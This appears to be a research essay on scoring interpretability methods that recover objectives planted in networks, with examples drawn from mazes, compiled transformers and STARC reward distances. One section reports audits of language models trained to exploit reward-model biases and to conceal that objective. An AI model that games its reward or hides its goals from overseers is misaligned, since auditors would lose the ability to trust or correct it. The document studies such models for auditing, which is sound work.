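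One of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the first instruction marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second averages these marks over all positions up to the current one, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
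3. It translates each operation separately into a small block of network, using ready-made designs.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

Researchers could plant a maze objective in a network in the same way. Suppose the input lists the squares of a small maze, one token per square. The program first marks the square with the cheese. In each later round, it marks every open square next to a marked one and records the round number. The mouse then steps to whichever neighbouring square the program marked first. Each round needs roughly one attention layer to look at the neighbours and one feed-forward layer to update the marks, so a network that can handle 20-step routes would have about 20 such pairs. To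 plant "reach the corner" instead, researchers would change only the first instruction, so that it marks the top right square.

These two networks would make a demanding test. In mazes with the cheese in the corner, they would take the same route and have nearly all the same activations, because the marks start from the same square. They would differ in the weights that place the first mark. A method that only recorded activations in these mazes would find almost no difference between the networks, but erasing the cheese from the input would remove the first network's target and leave the second unaffected.

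Researchers could also use compiling where no maze can reveal which reward a network has, as with the sparse and shaped corridor rewards. A programmer could write either reward into a network, along with instructions to compute values from it and compare actions by those values. On the causal view of goals, researchers would then know which reward the network has.

The drawback is that compiled networks look nothing like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own labelled place, so a method could find the objective just by listing the dimensions that are ever active. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more like trained ones by training a compression of the residual stream. The letter-counting network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but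 the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). It seemed to store each item's destination as a single number, whereas the program used a separate dimension for each possible destination. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

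*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a maze-solving network that works much like the program sketched above. Its units are the open squares of the maze, and activity spreads through them as in breadth-first search, which visits every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. None of its parameters depends on the size of the maze. The network's planning mechanism is known, but each maze comes with its start and goal already marked, so there is no preference between cheese and corner to recover. To study such a preference, researchers would have to add a part that selects the goal square.

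### Training with swapped activations

Geiger and colleagues developed a compromise called interchange intervention training. They write down an algorithm and assign each of its variables to a group of activations in an untrained or partly trained network. In each training step, they make the same swap in the network and in the algorithm, as they would to measure interchange intervention accuracy. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network also trains on ordinary inputs to learn the task itself.

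In the smallest example, a network computes AND correctly for every input, but 6 of its 32 possible swaps give the wrong output. A single training update on one swap corrects all six.

They also used the method on a navigation task, in which a network read a grid and a command to go to an object of a certain size, colour and shape, then produced a sequence of moves. The researchers assigned the target's three properties to three groups of 25 activations, and the horizontal and vertical distances to the target to two groups of 50. They then tested swaps on kinds of command absent from training. With unfamiliar combinations involving size, swaps led to exactly the predicted moves 36 per cent of the time after standard training. Interchange training, combined with training the same activations to predict the variables directly, raised this to 75 per cent. For routes in a new direction, the figure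 rose only from 0 to 12 per cent. A planted variable can therefore stop working as intended on unfamiliar inputs, and levels that distinguish between objectives may be unfamiliar to the network.

The original method has another gap, because it never tests the activations that the researchers have not assigned to anything. Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$ and has three parts, $A = x$, $B = x$ and $C = -x$, with the output

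$$3A + 2 + B + C$$

Only $A$ is assigned to the variable $x$. $B$ and $C$ cancel out, so every ordinary run and every swap of $A$ gives the right result. But if $x$ is 1 and we copy $B$ from a run where $x$ is 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, which shows that part of the computation passes through components that are supposed to do nothing.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) close this gap with a stricter version that also swaps the unassigned components during training and penalises the network whenever this changes its output. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers with known circuits, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. They trained the 16 main networks until every tested swap had the right effect, both inside and outside the circuit. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those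 of an ordinary trained network. Sun and Toneva likewise compiled their sorting and counting programs with Tracr and then converted the results into networks with more natural weights.

The penalty guarantees that unassigned components don't affect the output, but only on inputs like those used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit did affect the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. They also assigned variables to whole attention heads or layers, so a variable's position within a head is still unknown.

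For a mouse, the algorithm might have three variables: the mouse's position, the walls and the target square. All three are necessary, because the strict penalty would otherwise penalize the network for responding to the walls. For a cheese-seeking mouse, the target is the square with the cheese. Researchers would copy the target's activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere and train the mouse to go to the same square in the current maze. They would have to vary the position of the cheese during this training, because otherwise every swap would fit "the target is the corner" equally well. The benchmark could still restrict the methods it tests to mazes with the cheese in the corner.

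| Way of planting | What researchers know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a chosen reward | The reward, and the behaviour they have tested | The objective and how the network represents it |
| Compiling a program | Every variable and every step | Whether a method that succeeds here would succeed on a trained network |
| Training with strict swaps | Which components hold the chosen variables, for inputs like those in training | How the network computes each variable, and what it does with unfamiliar inputs |

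### A language model with a hidden objective

Researchers plant objectives in large language models by training, because they can't yet write a chatbot as a program. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their flaws. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later planted the same objective in the open model Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

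In the original training, Marks and colleagues first gave the model invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit all but a few of these biases and to hide its objective. The model also exploited the biases it had only read about, so it had learned more than a separate habit for each bias it was trained to exploit.

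Another test used biases that the documents had never mentioned. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which described a new preference, for instance for bullet points. The researchers compared how often the model catered to the preference when the article attributed it to reward models and when it attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The difference grew by 11 percentage points during training.

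The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the planted objective. Their successful techniques included behavioural tests, searches of the data and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people may be able to interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

A team succeeded if it could name the objective, and a large set of documents about biased reward models is a strong clue to it. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how the network represents the objective. The model might estimate what a reward model would like each time it writes an answer. Or it might have memorised a list of biases from the documents, then learned in the second stage to act on whatever is on the list. Both accounts predict that the model will exploit the biases left out of that stage. The news articles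 are evidence for the first account, because the preferences they describe weren't on any list, but a difference of 11 points is also consistent with a mixture of the two.

The evidence for the first account is weaker in the Llama version. It too exploited the biases left out of its second stage, but its preference for pleasing reward models rather than others in the news-article test grew only slightly, within the margin of error. How much it exploited the left-out biases also depended on the training method. Compared with before this stage, it exploited them less when Sheshadri and colleagues trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers, but more when they used direct preference optimisation, which trains on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The high-scoring answers were the same in both cases, so knowing what a model trained on isn't enough to predict how its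 objective will generalise.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature in the Llama model that is active when the model exploits any of several biases and when it reads the training documents. They interpret it as a sign that these habits share a mechanism. The feature could also represent the subject matter of the documents, since in the original Llama it was active on technical text, including text about machine learning. They do not report editing the feature to see whether the habits stopped. A further test could use biases that appear only in the prompt. If the feature is active when the model exploits these biases, and suppressing it stops the exploitation, it is probably part of the model's representation of the objective.

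### Traces of the training material

The worry that a finding reflects the training material is well founded. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 language models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

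$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ stands for the middle-layer activations at token $j$ of text $x$, and $N$ is the number of texts. The researchers translated the differences into words and also used them as steering vectors. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", even though the texts were unrelated to finance.

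An AI agent used these results to try to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With five questions to the models, it got at least the broad subject right for 91 per cent of them. An agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, with 50 questions. But the agent with the results earned one of the top two grades for only 30 per cent of the models, and for most models those grades required specific details. Knowing the subject is also not enough to identify the objective, because a model that recommends risky investments and one that warns against them could both leave traces that translate as "stocks".

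Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can predict the texts slightly better by always favouring baking. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's activations along the direction of $\bar{\delta}$ with those of the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning texts in all three models they tried. It also improved predictions of unrelated text in two of the three, as one would expect if the trace were a bias that helps only with the narrow subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

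### Separating the objective from the planting

To find out what a method detects, researchers could train pairs of models on the same material with opposite objectives. For example, both models could see the same recipes and the same claims about reward models, but one would learn to add chocolate and the other to leave it out. If a method gives the same answer for both, it has detected the subject of the training rather than the objective. Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem with their planted rules, where the output of most tools depended mainly on the fact being examined and its value, whether or not the model's decision depended on that fact. Only gradient-based tools, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each input, reliably helped an AI agent predict the model's decisions, by 3 to 5 percentage points. This advantage appeared only when the model gave no explanation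 or a false one. When the model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool.

A second control is to plant the same behaviour in different ways. Szablewski and colleagues did this while keeping the behaviour about equally frequent. They used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the right answer 41.1 per cent of the time for models with directly planted behaviours, and 16.3 per cent of the time for models that had learned the behaviour by imitating those models' answers. This may be because the imitators never saw the oddly uniform training material. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared models that learned a behaviour from documents about it with models that learned it from demonstrations. Among models given the milder of two kinds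 of training in concealment, tools that examine internals raised an AI investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on demonstrations.

A lower score doesn't prove that the earlier successes came from traces, because the imitators may also represent the behaviour less legibly. Researchers could test this more conclusively by removing the trace, replacing the activations along $\bar{\delta}$ as Minder and colleagues did. If the model still pursues its objective but the method no longer finds it, the method was relying on the trace. If the behaviour disappears too, the direction may have been part of how the model pursued the objective, but researchers would need to check that the edit hadn't simply damaged the model.

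It would be better to avoid the traces in the first place, but researchers disagree about how. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible. Even one unrelated text for every ten on the subject made the traces much weaker, though one of the models then also learned less of what it was supposed to learn. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts and found that the oracles' accuracy fell clearly in two of eight comparisons, rose clearly in two and hardly changed in four. *How to train your model organism* advises against adding chat data indiscriminately and proposes averaging the weights of the tuned and original models:

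$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

A smaller $q$ brings the model closer to its original state but weakens the planted behaviour. The paper therefore recommends measuring the behaviour both on inputs that should trigger it and on matched inputs that should not. According to its survey of earlier test models, the audit of the Haiku model reported only how often the planted behaviour occurred.

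Planting can also make a network harder to interpret than one trained normally. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their strictly trained networks, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. These small gradients may be why some gradient-based circuit-finding methods did badly on their benchmark. Running the same methods on ordinary networks trained for the same tasks would help show whether the methods or the planting caused the low scores.

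## Scoring a recovered objective by behaviour or by representation

When researchers plant an objective for other teams to identify, the simplest format for scoring the answers is multiple choice. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, or for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. People chose correctly 53.0 per cent of the time when the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. They were right 34.9 per cent of the time with a forecast of the agent's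 rewards, 28.7 per cent with a description of its next action, and 22.5 per cent with a map of the parts of the picture that most influenced that action.

Multiple choice suits goals that look different in play, and Towers and colleagues designed their goals to look different. But it gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, and it assumes that each agent learned the goal its reward described. A team that correctly reported that the CoinRun agent runs to the right would lose marks, because the reward was for the coin. The options can also give away the answer. With the reward forecast, people identified the life-losing agent 50.5 per cent of the time, probably because its forecast was the only negative one, and did little better than chance on the other three agents.

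### Counting matching actions

A benchmark that accepts free answers needs a measure of how close an answer is. The most direct one is the share of situations in which the recovered objective and the planted one call for the same action:

$$B(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(\theta,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{\text{recovered}}(\theta,s) = a_{\text{planted}}(\theta,s)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of test situations, each a square $s$ in a level $\theta$, and the bracket is 1 if the two actions match. If researchers planted the objective only by training on a reward, they should compare the recovered objective with what the agent actually does.

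The result depends almost entirely on the levels in $D$. On training levels with the cheese in the corner, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" both score 100 per cent. Mixing in a few distinguishing levels hardly helps. If a share $\beta$ of the levels are distinguishing, in the notation of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an objective that gets every action wrong on those levels and right on the rest still scores $1-\beta$ overall, or 95 per cent when $\beta$ is 0.05. A benchmark should therefore report agreement on distinguishing levels separately, and use squares where the two objectives have no good action in common.

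Scoring by behaviour can also miss a preference between equally good actions. Arghal and colleagues score their language model by the share of its moves that are optimal. In one experiment, they gave it grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, but its share of optimal moves was almost the same as in matching grids without a key (76.0 against 74.3 per cent). The score can't detect this attraction to keys because it accepts any optimal move. Their other measure could detect it, since it compares how often the model takes each action with how often an optimal policy would if it picked at random among equally good moves.

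### STARC: comparing the rewards themselves

Counting actions ignores how much each disagreement matters. If the submission is a reward function, a benchmark can compare it with the planted reward directly, but simply subtracting one from the other can mislead. Doubling every reward moves the function far from the original without changing behaviour. A tiny reward for cheese and an equally tiny penalty for it are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a family of distances of the same name, short for "standardised reward comparison". The calculation has three steps.

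The first is to canonicalise, which means replacing each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. One recipe uses any fixed policy $\pi$ and its value function $V^\pi$ under the reward in question:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

This is how much the agent gains or loses by taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. In the four-square corridor, let $\pi$ be "always step right". Stepping left in square 2 then has a canonical reward of $0 + 0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.9 = -0.171$ under the sparse reward, and $-0.7 + 0.9 \times 3.81 - 2.9 = -0.171$ under the shaped one.

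| Action | Sparse reward | Shaped reward | Canonical version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in square 1 (into the wall) | 0 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| Left in square 2 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.171 |
| Left in square 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.19 |
| Right in squares 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.2, 1.1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The second step is to normalise the canonical reward by dividing it by its overall size, here the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 0.268. The three negative entries become −0.30, −0.64 and −0.71. Doubling the original reward would double both the entries and the size, so the normalised reward would stay the same.

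Finally, we measure the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate take half the ordinary straight-line distance, so that the answer lies between 0 and 1:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|$$

The two corridor rewards are identical after the first step, so the distance between them is 0. A reward of −1 for reaching the cheese would reverse every sign, so its distance from both would be 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

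They also prove that the distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose $R_1$ is the planted reward and $R_2$ the recovered one, and someone replaces policy $\pi_1$ with a policy $\pi_2$ that is at least as good according to $R_2$. The loss under the planted reward is then at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \leq U\left(\max_{\pi} J_1(\pi) - \min_{\pi} J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always allows some large loss. In 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, against 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that ignores the dynamics of the environment.

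STARC is stricter than a comparison of best actions. For the mouse with three exits, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and rewards of 3, 1 and 2 have the same best exit but different second-best exits, and the distance between them is 0.5 if $\pi$ picks an exit at random. Like counting actions, STARC can't separate "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner" if the cheese is always in the corner, because both give the same reward for every step and the distance is 0. To separate them we have to move the cheese. If the cheese is at the left end of the corridor, and the corner reward gives a point for every step that ends at the right end, the distance is 0.99 when $\pi$ is "always step right" and 0.91 when it is "always step left".

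The choice of $\pi$ can matter much more than that. Suppose the cheese is back at the right end, and a reward gives 1 for every step to the right and 0 for anything else. Its distance from the sparse reward is 0.95 with the first policy and 0.46 with the second. All STARC distances agree about which pairs are at distance 0, but a benchmark has to fix how the distance is computed before other values can be compared. Skalse and Abate avoid picking a policy by canonicalising each reward to the equivalent reward with the smallest overall size.

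STARC compares rewards as though the same kind of far-sighted agent will optimise both. With this last reward, an agent that looked ahead would pace back and forth to collect the point for stepping right repeatedly, which is why the distance isn't 0, but an agent that considered only its next step would walk straight to the cheese. A reward can therefore score poorly on STARC even if it predicts every step correctly when paired with the right planner.

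STARC is also hard to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but they estimated it at about 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 2. Their estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. They suspect the error arises because the method adds up absolute values, so noise never cancels. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order. In small mazes, a benchmark can avoid the problem by calculating the distance exactly.

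### Scoring swaps

For a representational score, each team submits, besides an objective, an algorithm for pursuing it and the places in the network where the algorithm's variables are. The benchmark then scores the algorithm by its interchange intervention accuracy.

*MIB* already works this way for language models. If a team has found the activations that hold the carried 1 when a model adds two numbers, copying them from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

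Researchers need to choose the pairs carefully so that rival variables predict different results. For multiple-choice questions, *MIB* considers two variables, the position of the right answer in the list and the letter that labels it. In some pairs, the questions differ in both. Copying the position from the other question should then make the model give the letter at that position in the original question, while copying the letter should make it give the other question's letter.

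Two further rules would make the score fairer. Every team should predict the result of every swap in a common pool, including swaps of variables that only a rival has named. Otherwise a team could name one variable just before the output, predict that swapping it changes the next move, and get full marks for an account that explains nothing. The score should also allow for chance. If $m$ is the share of swaps a team predicts correctly and $m_0$ is the share that guessing would get right, a natural scale is

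$$\text{score} = \frac{m - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect set of predictions. *MIB* rescales its circuit scores similarly, so that 0 stands for a network with every component disabled and 1 for the full network, and it includes random circuits as a check.

### Three teams and one planted mouse

Suppose that researchers plant an objective in a mouse that looks ahead. Its program puts a reward on the square with the cheese, works out the value of every other square by passing values back from neighbour to neighbour, and steps to the neighbour with the highest value. The researchers plant this with strict swap training, so they know which activations hold the target and the values. They give the competing teams only mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner. Three teams submit answers:

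- The cheese team submits "reach the cheese", with a planner that looks ahead.
- The step team submits "get closer at every step". It writes this as the shaped reward, with a planner that considers only the reward for the next step.
- The corner team submits "go to the top-right", with a planner that looks ahead.

The benchmark makes two kinds of swap, always at a junction with two ways forward, so guessing is right half the time. A target swap copies in the target from a maze where the cheese lies the other way. The cheese and step teams predict that the mouse will change direction, and the corner team predicts that it won't. A planning swap changes the value of a square several steps along the mouse's route, copying in the value from a maze where that square is in a dead end. The cheese and corner teams predict that the mouse will go the other way, because its plan is now worse. The step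 team predicts no change, because it thinks only the reward for the next step matters.

The numbers below are invented, except the STARC distances, which were calculated for the corridor with "always step right" as $\pi$. Suppose the mouse changes direction in 92 of 100 target swaps and 90 of 100 planning swaps.

| Measure | Cheese team | Step team | Corner team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions, training levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
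| Matching actions, distinguishing levels | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| STARC distance, cheese in the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STARC distance, cheese at the other end | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Target swaps predicted correctly | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| Planning swaps predicted correctly | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| All swaps predicted correctly | 91% | 51% | 49% |
| Score for all swaps after allowing for chance | 0.82 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

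Only the planning swaps distinguish the cheese team from the step team; the behavioural measures don't, even when the cheese is moved. If the step team had written its objective as one point for every step that brings the mouse closer, it would have made the same predictions about the mouse's route but scored worse on STARC.

The bottom rows are less satisfactory because the two teams have nearly equal scores for all swaps, even though the step team predicted every move the mouse makes in any maze and the corner team predicted the wrong destination in most distinguishing levels. The corner team got its score by describing how the mouse plans. If the benchmark used three planning swaps for every target swap, the corner team would predict 69.5 per cent of them correctly and the step team 30.5 per cent, despite the corner team having the wrong goal.

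The cheese team's lead is stronger evidence about the planner than about the reward. A fourth team could combine the shaped reward with a planner that looks ahead, and it would predict every swap in the table exactly as the cheese team did, because under both accounts the mouse turns back when a square on its route loses value. A benchmark that tested only targets and plans would therefore give both teams the same score. To find out which reward the network stores, the benchmark would have to swap the stored rewards, which the researchers can do because they know where the planted program stores them.

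Reporting results separately for each kind of swap shows readers what each team got right. A single average over all swaps depends mostly on which swaps the designers included.

### What a representational score can add

The best argument for scoring internals is that they can show how a network will behave before anyone has found a level where the candidate objectives predict different behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training string: accept strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or accept only those that are also properly nested. The training data contained no strings like ")(", which the first rule accepts and the second rejects.

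The researchers examined how the models processed ordinary training strings. In some models, an attention head (a component that determines which tokens are read) treated the points where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones differently from the rest. These models usually applied the nesting rule to new strings on which the rules disagreed. The attention patterns improved predictions of which rule a model would apply, even after Li and colleagues allowed for training settings such as the number of layers. The models are classifiers rather than agents, but evidence taken only from inputs on which the two rules agree still helped to tell which rule a model had learned, and behaviour on other inputs later confirmed it.

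The target swaps in the example have no such advantage, because they need a maze with the cheese somewhere else, where researchers could just watch the mouse instead. The comparison would be more useful if the benchmark limited the teams to evidence from training levels. For instance, a team could erase the target variable while the cheese is in the corner, or write a new square into it by hand.

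A representational score also penalises lucky guesses if teams must say where in the network the variables are. A team that guesses "cheese" without looking at the network gets full marks for behaviour, but it doesn't know which activations to name, and naming random ones would score no better than chance. If the benchmark supplied the locations, the guess would score as well as a careful analysis.

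The location is useful in itself to anyone who plans to change the network, because they can try to edit the target there. The difference between the cheese and step teams could also matter, because an agent that looks ahead may respond differently to further training than one that considers only its next step.

### Where it can go wrong

A correct answer may fail because it uses different variables from the network's. Suppose the planted network stores the cheese's column in the maze, but a team says that it stores how far the cheese is to the right of the mouse. In the source maze, the mouse is in column 2 and the cheese is in column 5, three columns to the right. In the base maze, the mouse is in column 6. After the swap, the team expects the mouse to go right three columns, to column 9, but it goes left, to column 5. The team has the right objective and is wrong only about how the network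 stores the cheese's position.

The step team could make a similar defence. To reward a step for bringing the mouse closer, the network has to measure the distance to the cheese, and it might do that by passing values back from the cheese. If so, changing a value further along the route changes the reward for the next step, and the step team's objective also predicts the results of the planning swaps. Its answer is then close to a redescription of the planted program. A benchmark can prevent such arguments by requiring each team to commit to its predictions before the swaps, but this would only decide who wins and leave open whether the two accounts were different.

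Results also depend on which translations from activations to variables researchers allow. Sutter and colleagues gave three-layer networks two pairs of inputs and had them judge whether the inputs were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With linear translations, the match with a proposed algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easiest to find in earlier layers. With non-linear translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the result no longer helped locate the variables.

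Flexible translations can produce false matches, and competition makes this problem worse. In a 2025 contest based on *MIB*, teams submitted a location and a translation, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components brought substantial improvements. Some of the improvement may be real, but a higher score alone can't show that, because false matches can also raise scores. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) allows only linear maps because of this risk.

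Linear maps are a convention too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the same dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers think arbitrary linear maps from brain activity to a model are too permissive and others think they are too restrictive. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable non-linearly, though small networks trained for particular tasks do provide examples. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the underlying theory doesn't specify which swaps to test. Benchmark designers have to choose them, and the three-team example shows how much that choice can change the ranking.

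A benchmark can reduce some of these problems by fixing the type of translation and testing on inputs that no team has seen. *MIB* keeps a private test set for its recipient-naming task, with names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data, which should expose translations that only work on familiar names. Behavioural scores also depend on such choices, since a STARC distance can double with a different $\pi$, but designers can make those choices without knowing anything about the network.

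The most serious limit is that many planted networks have no correct answer to compare with. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* notes that swap tests usually require researchers to specify a complete algorithm before they study the model, and training on a reward doesn't supply one. Researchers can still test whether a team's own predictions about swaps are correct, but they can't say that the team has found the planted mechanism. Representational correspondence is therefore undefined for the language models with hidden objectives, and a benchmark should leave that entry blank rather than record a zero.

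### One score, two scores or a conditional one

The simplest way to use both kinds of evidence is a weighted average, $wB + (1-w)R$, where $B$ is agreement on distinguishing levels and $R$ is the share of swaps predicted correctly. With equal weights and the figures in the table, the cheese team gets 95.5, the step team 75.5 and the corner team 44.5. If the benchmark instead used three planning swaps per target swap and gave behaviour a weight of 30 per cent, the corner team would overtake the step team, 61 to 51. A single score suits a contest that must have one winner and whose weights are announced in advance. It is a bad guide to whether an answer is safe to rely on, because a team that gets the goal wrong can make up the points by describing the planner well.

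Two separate scores are better for people who develop methods. A high behavioural score with a low representational one, like the step team's, shows that the method predicts the agent well but may have misdescribed its workings. *MIB* did something similar because researchers were using "faithfulness" both for finding the components that help a model do a task and for finding every component that affects how it does it. It replaced faithfulness with two measures and did not average them, so readers can pick the score that fits their purpose. Someone who only wants to imitate an agent needs only the behavioural score. Skalse and Abate note that such a person doesn't need the agent's true preferences, as long as the inferred ones help to copy it, whereas someone who wants to understand the agent's motives does.

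For an auditor who must judge an agent before it meets new situations, the representational score is useful only if it helps predict what the agent will do there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. A benchmark could test whether the score helps. Its designers would plant objectives in many networks and withhold the levels on which the candidate objectives predict different behaviour. For each network, a team would pick the candidate with the best representational score, using only the training levels, and predict the agent's moves on the withheld levels. The score would count as useful only if these predictions beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that every network has the most common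 objective.

The bracket models provide some evidence that internals could pass such a test. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) provides more, using variables that affect a language model's answers on ordinary inputs to predict whether its answers will be correct on unfamiliar ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more cautious and describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

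The test might also favour evidence other than swaps. Li and colleagues disabled the heads that predicted the nesting rule and found that some kinds suppressed the rule rather than supporting it. A score based on interventions could have counted those heads as evidence against nesting, even though their presence correctly predicted it. A few of the single-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings and instead judged each string by its first bracket. A benchmark that offered only the two expected rules would have had no right answer for these models.

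For the three teams, the conditional rule would support the cheese team over the corner team if target evidence predicted the hidden levels. It could not test the planning swaps that separate the cheese team from the step team, because those two teams predict the same moves on every hidden level. An auditor who cares only about where the mouse will go can accept either answer, but someone who intends to retrain the mouse can't and would need both scores.
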